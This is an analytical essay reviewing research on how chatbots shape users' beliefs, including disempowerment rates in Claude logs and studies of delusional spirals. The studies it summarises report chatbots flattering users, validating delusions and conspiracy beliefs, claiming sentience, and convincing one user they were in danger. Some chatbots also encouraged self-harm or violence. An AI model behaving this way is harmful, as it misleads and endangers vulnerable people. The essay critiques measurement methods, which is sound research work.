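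At rates this low, false positives could make up much of the total. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations, all from the 110,233 that passed the screening. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those 110,233 as severe, that would produce about 1,100 false positives. The researchers think the screening may have reduced false positives, but they did not formally test this.

The researchers tested the check for actual distortion even less. They refined its instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have wrongly flagged many conversations when they searched for those examples. That is some evidence that the check isn't wildly inaccurate, but it needs to be very accurate for the 0.048% figure to be reliable. That figure represents about 720 conversations, from a group of roughly 7,200 with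 moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Wrongly flagging a tenth of that group would be enough to produce all 720.

These cases are unlikely to all be mistakes. One summary describes about 50 conversations in which users came to believe things such as elaborate conspiracy theories and thanked Claude for its help. Some users then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

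The researchers call their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, partly because users may never realise they were misled. But false positives make the figures too high, and nobody has measured whether they outweigh the missed cases. The rates for the three kinds of distortion can't be added together, because a chatbot could both distort a user's view of their partner and write the break-up message in the same conversation.

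Even with perfect labels, 0.048% would not be an estimate of stance drift. Opus did not record the user's stance before and after Claude's replies, or whether any movement was towards Claude's stance. The count leaves out people who moved towards an accurate view, or who changed their minds on a contested question like rent control without adopting a false belief. It may also include people whose beliefs didn't change, such as someone who already believed that a neighbour was spying on them and confronted the neighbour after Claude agreed.

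### Approval and the trend over a year

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so to study trends the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations with signs of actual action distortion, which makes sense because those signs often included regret.

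*Who's in Charge?* also reports a low approval rate for actual distortion of value judgements. That result deserves little weight because the researchers could not find a genuine example to test the classifier on.

High approval could be a problem if a company trains its chatbot on these ratings. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did little to increase or reduce the share of disempowering ones.

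The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. The share also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple errors, fewer people give a thumbs-down for them, and emotional conversations become a larger share of the conversations that get rated.

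### When the chatbot already agrees

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user already thought. False precision was the next most common way, such as giving a percentage chance that someone was in love with the user, and invented facts were rarer. These conversations were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, users asked whether someone's glances, emojis or slow replies were signs of love, Claude confirmed that they were, and the users came back with more evidence.

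Most of the groups showed this kind of escalation. However, Claude judged this from each group's summary, which covered about 55 conversations on average, so the judgement may not describe every conversation in the group. The study also found that users rarely questioned what Claude told them, but this is partly because the instructions for a "severe" rating included the user rarely or never pushing back.

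Reinforcement of this kind can be invisible to a stance detector. Suppose a user thinks that a colleague is in love with them, at 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the chatbot takes the same position. Encouraged, the user moves to 0.8, and the chatbot follows. A labeller that records only "for" and "against" would find no change. The gap between them is zero at the start and at the end, so there is no convergence either. By the formula used earlier, the user's part is

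|0.4 − 0.4| − |0.8 − 0.4| = −0.4

The negative result means the user moved away from the chatbot's original position. An analyst could take this as evidence that the chatbot had no influence, even though its encouragement caused the shift.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that suggests how much a detector might miss. Participants switched to the AI's opposing side in 21.0% of responses and weakened their view without switching in another 9.0%. In 28.7%, the AI agreed with them and they became more confident. A detector that counted only changes of side would have missed both the weakened views and the increases in confidence.

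Those figures depend on how often the AI agreed with people, and some of the movement was probably noise. In 19.3% of responses, participants moved against the AI's stance, for example by abandoning a view it had supported. Participants also often misperceived the AI's stance. This is a problem for log analysis too, because someone may become more confident after misreading a balanced reply as agreement.

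An analyst can catch some reinforcement by recording how strongly users hold their views and checking whether those who already agree with the chatbot become more firmly convinced. They should compare these users with similar ones whose chatbot stayed neutral, because people may become firmer in a view just from writing about the subject. The comparison could also reveal reinforcement that produces no visible change. For example, a suspicion about a colleague that might normally fade by the next morning could persist because a chatbot confirmed it.

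This won't work for users who start at the top of the scale. Their measured certainty can't rise, though a chatbot may still make them more likely to act.

### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026) looks at severe cases in detail. Its researchers, most at Stanford, collected logs through a survey about harm from chatbots and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs, from 19 people, contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

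The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 possible codes, which they reduced to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Gemini 3 Flash then applied them to every message, with the three previous messages as context.

Codes for sycophancy appeared in over 70% of the chatbots' messages, although the paper's introduction puts the figure above 80%. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. About half of the logs included discussions of AI sentience, and about half included invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

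The researchers also measured how much likelier a chatbot was than usual to send certain messages soon after certain messages from the user.

| The user's message | What the chatbot expressed within three messages | Compared with usual |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic interest | Romantic interest | 7.4 times |
| Romantic interest | Claims or hints of sentience | 3.9 times |
| Treating the chatbot as a person | Claims or hints of sentience | 2.3 times |
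| Treating the chatbot as a person | Romantic interest | 1.5 times |

These results show chatbots following users' lead, which is consistent with sycophancy, but they don't show users moving towards a chatbot's position. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation lasted on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

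The chatbots' responses to people in crisis were inconsistent. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. There were 82 messages about violence towards others, and the paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged it.

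### What a sample chosen for harm can support

Like other donated logs, these can't show how common a problem is. Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so the logs also can't show whether sycophancy makes delusional spirals more likely. Judging whether 70% is unusually high would require applying the same codes to logs from people who used the same chatbots without coming to harm.

The figure might be ordinary. GPT-4o produced 81% of the messages for which the researchers knew the model, and in the experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone with no detectable effect on their opinions. An experiment with one short conversation can't rule out an effect from months of flattery, but its result does mean that analysts shouldn't use a count of sycophantic messages as a measure of changed beliefs.

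A large share of the messages also came from a few people. One participant contributed 31% of the messages and two contributed 48%, while five gave the researchers only one conversation each. Totals across all messages may therefore mainly reflect how a few people used their chatbots.

Gemini probably also applied the codes too often. In a sample of 280 randomly chosen messages, each checked for one code, Gemini found the code in 49 and a majority of three human raters found it in 25. The error varied between codes. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, so the counts of 69 and 82 include no obvious false positives, but Gemini may have missed other such messages.

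In one case, a user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. In another, a user started writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters, so an analyst who excluded role-play would have missed the start of that change.

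### Did the chatbot lead or follow?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how much each side influenced the other. This is probably the closest that a log study has come to measuring changes in belief directly. The researchers labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then modelled the chance that the next one would:

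log-odds of a delusional user message = user's baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then decays, so the influence builds up if more delusional messages arrive before it has faded. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

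The table gives the model's estimates. The half-life is how many messages the influenced party sends before the influence of one delusional message falls by half. The last column shows the average influence as an effect on the odds.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
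| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. The strongest effect overall was the chatbot's on itself, as it tended to keep endorsing delusions once it had started. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from a bad reply as well as whether they avoid giving one.

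To test whether the chatbots were only echoing their users, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, and its predictions became significantly worse. This is a test of Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. The result is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it doesn't prove cause. The researchers point out that an experiment designed to produce delusions would be unethical.

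The labels are a bigger weakness than the statistics. For each message it labelled, the labeller also saw the three messages before it, including the chatbot's. This can make the chatbot appear to have influenced the user when it hasn't, as can happen when a stance labeller sees the chatbot's replies.

Sycophancy could also make chatbots appear to influence users' beliefs, as in the earlier example of users who never changed their minds. The labeller missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, and about a third of the messages it flagged were false positives. If a chatbot repeats a delusion that the labeller missed, its reply will help predict the user's next delusional message without having caused it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for labelling errors.

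The labels also don't record which delusion a message endorsed. If a user rejected the chatbot's claim to be sentient but announced a new theory of gravity, the model would count this as the chatbot's delusion spreading to the user. The researchers didn't estimate the effect of replies that challenged a delusion, so the study doesn't show whether disagreement would have helped.

The method could still be useful for studying stance drift. An analyst could replace "endorses a delusion" with "supports rent control", label each message without showing the labeller the other side's replies, and run the model on the labels alone, which would expose less of people's text. The main difficulty is that these 19 people sent their chatbots thousands of messages, many on the same few themes, while a typical user might mention rent control twice.

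### Later studies of ordinary use

Newer log studies have better data on what chatbots do than on how users change. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 from different users, and then selected those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This suggests the newer model reinforces users' views less, but the rate doesn't show what users thought after reading Claude's replies.

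Zu's study of politics in public chatbot logs labels only users' messages, so it can't show whether anyone moved towards a chatbot's position. The data also includes the chatbots' replies, which somebody could label.

Recruited participants provide more repeated answers. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed one assigned subject, such as climate change or health misinformation, with one of four language models over four weeks. This is a good way to study slow changes of opinion, but unlike users in ordinary logs, the participants didn't choose the subject or when to raise it.

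None of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appears to have published a log study that compares users' stances before and after a chatbot's replies to see whether they moved towards the chatbot's position. Anthropic's two Opus models would be a good place to start. If the company had randomly assigned some users to each model during a test, it could check whether users of the less sycophantic one ended their conversations less sure that they had been right about their partner.
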